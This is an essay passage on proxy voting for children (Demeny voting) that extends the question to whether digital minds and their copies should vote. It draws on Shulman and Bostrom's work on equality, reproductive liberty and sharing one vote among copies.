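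In a July 2021 speech, J. D. Vance, then running for the Senate in Ohio, proposed giving votes to children and letting their parents control them. He argued that parents deserve more say because they have a greater stake in the country's future. This argument makes the extra vote a reward for the parent, as opponents suspect it is. The speech caused an uproar when it resurfaced during his 2024 campaign for vice president, and his office called the idea a "thought experiment", according to National Catholic Register's *Should Parents Vote on Behalf of Their Kids?* Also in 2024, Hirofumi Yoshimura, the governor of Osaka, proposed that Japan give people votes from birth and have parents cast them for their children.

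Kleinfeld and Sachs suggest that nobody took up the idea earlier because split votes were hard to count before computers, and because proxy votes would have changed little when most adults were raising children. Proxy votes would change more today, but three-quarters of American adults don't live with a child under eighteen, so most voters would have to agree to reduce their own share of power.

That self-interest makes the failure of Demeny voting weaker evidence about principle. Demeny voting would also affect elections much sooner than ordinary births do. In the hypothetical electorate used earlier, after eighteen years of larger families, group A still has 20 percent of the adults, but its families have 31.9 percent of the children. Proxy votes would immediately give A's adults 22.7 percent of all votes. Without proxy votes, A would reach that share in about year 32 if all its children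 stayed in the group, or in about year 41 if 15 percent of them left. In Israel, proxy votes would raise the Haredi share of the vote from about a tenth to about a seventh.

People might therefore oppose Demeny voting because of who would gain. But the German opponents mainly objected that one adult would cast several votes. That would be true even if every group had families of the same size, whereas it isn't true of a mother whose grown-up children vote for themselves.

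### Minds that could own a vote

If the vote belongs to the child because of what she is and how the law treats her, a digital mind might have the same claim. Political theorists usually use one of two principles to decide who belongs in the electorate. The all-affected principle gives people a say in decisions that affect their interests. The all-subjected principle gives them a say in the laws they must obey.

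Neither is enough without some account of who can have interests or obey a law. Legislation already affects software, but it also affects rivers and viruses. Legal personality doesn't settle the matter, because a legislature can grant it to almost anything, as New Zealand's did for the Whanganui River in 2017.

A demanding version of the all-subjected principle requires that voters be able to recognise the law as legitimate. A driverless car can follow the speed limit in the same way it avoids a wall, without recognising that the limit has authority over it. Judging whether an authority is legitimate takes moral reasoning, and it is uncertain whether any machine will be capable of moral reasoning in the relevant sense.

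The all-affected principle needs a different test. It is more plausible to require that a voter have interests of its own and be able to make political judgements than to rely on autonomy or consciousness alone. If only autonomous beings have interests that count, small children's interests don't count, which can't be right. If consciousness is enough, babies and many animals qualify.

A digital mind that could suffer but couldn't make political judgements would, like a small child, deserve protection but be unable to vote. Supporters of Demeny voting would have to say who should vote on its behalf, and the company that made it would be the obvious one to claim that right. The argument for letting parents vote for their children depends on parents' love for them, so it doesn't support the company's claim. But if a legislature let the company vote for the minds it made, the company could create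 a million that never matured and cast all their votes itself, without having to train them to be loyal.

Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same abilities and conscious experience and differ only in how they came into existence. Equal status doesn't always mean identical treatment, but the principle makes it hard to deny a vote to a digital mind capable of judgment merely because a company made it to win an election. Nobody would deny a Quebecer a vote because her parents had her for the nation. The explanation that most protects children would therefore also protect manufactured voters.

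### Equality against liberty

Shulman and Bostrom describe a conflict between political equality, which gives each qualifying mind the same vote, and reproductive liberty, which lets people have as many offspring as they choose. If digital minds have both, they will soon outvote everyone else. To avoid this, a society must either favour humans over minds with an equal claim, or restrict reproduction in ways that would violate the liberty of humans.

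They find the same problem in a universal basic income. If humans and rapidly multiplying digital minds received equal payments, the amount would soon fall below what a human needs to live. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Few people think it unfair that disabled people receive benefits others don't, and governments could similarly pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive.

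That is a good answer about money, but it doesn't help with votes. A disabled woman's benefit can meet her needs without making anyone else's benefit worth less, as long as the budget is large enough, but an extra vote for one person always reduces the influence of the others.

Reproductive liberty protects people's bodies, their intimate relationships and their hope of raising a family, and a company has none of these. A company does have an interest in using its computers profitably, but governments routinely restrict such interests, as when they require a drug company to get approval before it sells a medicine. American courts give companies some constitutional rights, including a right to political speech, partly to protect the rights of the people who act through them. That reasoning doesn't extend to reproductive liberty, because shareholders don't have children through a company. A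 law that stopped a company from making a million voters would take away nothing comparable to what India's government took from the men it forcibly sterilized in Uttawar.

A digital mind that wanted offspring would have a better claim to reproductive freedom, since it might care about them as a parent does. Bostrom and Shulman think such freedoms need adjusting for beings with superhuman abilities, comparing this to campaign finance laws that limit how billionaires exercise free speech. A mind limited to one successor every twenty years would keep much of what people value in having a family. But a company might design minds that longed to copy themselves, then defend its own expansion as their reproductive freedom. Courts would need to consider who paid for the hardware and who profited from the offspring.

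### One vote for a thousand copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves should share one vote with all their copies. This rule would leave people free to make copies without letting them win elections by doing so. If a woman called Ana makes 999 copies of herself, each of the thousand Anas has a thousandth of a vote. As long as they agree, the election turns out as it would have with one Ana.

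The objection to discounting siblings seems to apply to copies too, because they would have less power than other people through no fault of their own. Shulman and Bostrom mention one possible answer, that an exact copy may not be a new person but another instance of the same one. A single vote for all the copies would then be one person, one vote. This is easiest to believe in the first few minutes after copying. After a year, one Ana may have a dying friend and another a new job in a different city, and it would be absurd to imprison one for a crime the other had committed in that time.

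Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies could share some rights and responsibilities, such as a reputation or the rights to an invention, just as a person today answers for what she did last year. That makes sense for things Ana did before she was copied, but elections decide which laws each copy will live under afterward.

Consent is a better answer. If Ana knew the rule when she copied herself, every copy remembers agreeing to it, whereas no child can remember agreeing to have five siblings. The copies have the same kind of reason to accept their small share as anyone has to keep a promise she made the day before.

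Even so, democracies don't let people sell their votes or sign them away for life, partly because people may need their votes later. A thousand Anas working in the same warehouse could all suffer under a bad safety law and have only one vote between them to change it. Politicians could neglect them for the same reason that, according to Kleinfeld and Sachs, they neglect children.

The law could give each copy a full vote once it differed enough from the others. In *Ideas wanted*, participants objected that a designer could easily evade any required percentage of difference. One added that if a government decides how offspring must differ from their parents so that they will vote differently, it might as well skip the election and set the policy itself.

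Sharing one vote among copies would harm Ana if someone else made the copies. A company that made 999 copies of her without her permission would reduce her vote to a thousandth. If it then retrained the copies, it would control almost all of what used to be her vote, and it could do the same to every opponent whose mind it could copy. The law would have to leave Ana's vote whole unless she had chosen to make the copies, and it would also have to decide what the copies made against her will should get.

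Vote sharing would also do little to stop a company that trained its own minds, because the company has no vote to divide. A court could treat the first mind as the original and split one vote among all its copies, but the company could then make each mind slightly different and call every one an original. Officials would have to decide how similar two minds must be before they share a vote, even though identical twins, who can also be very similar, each have a whole vote.
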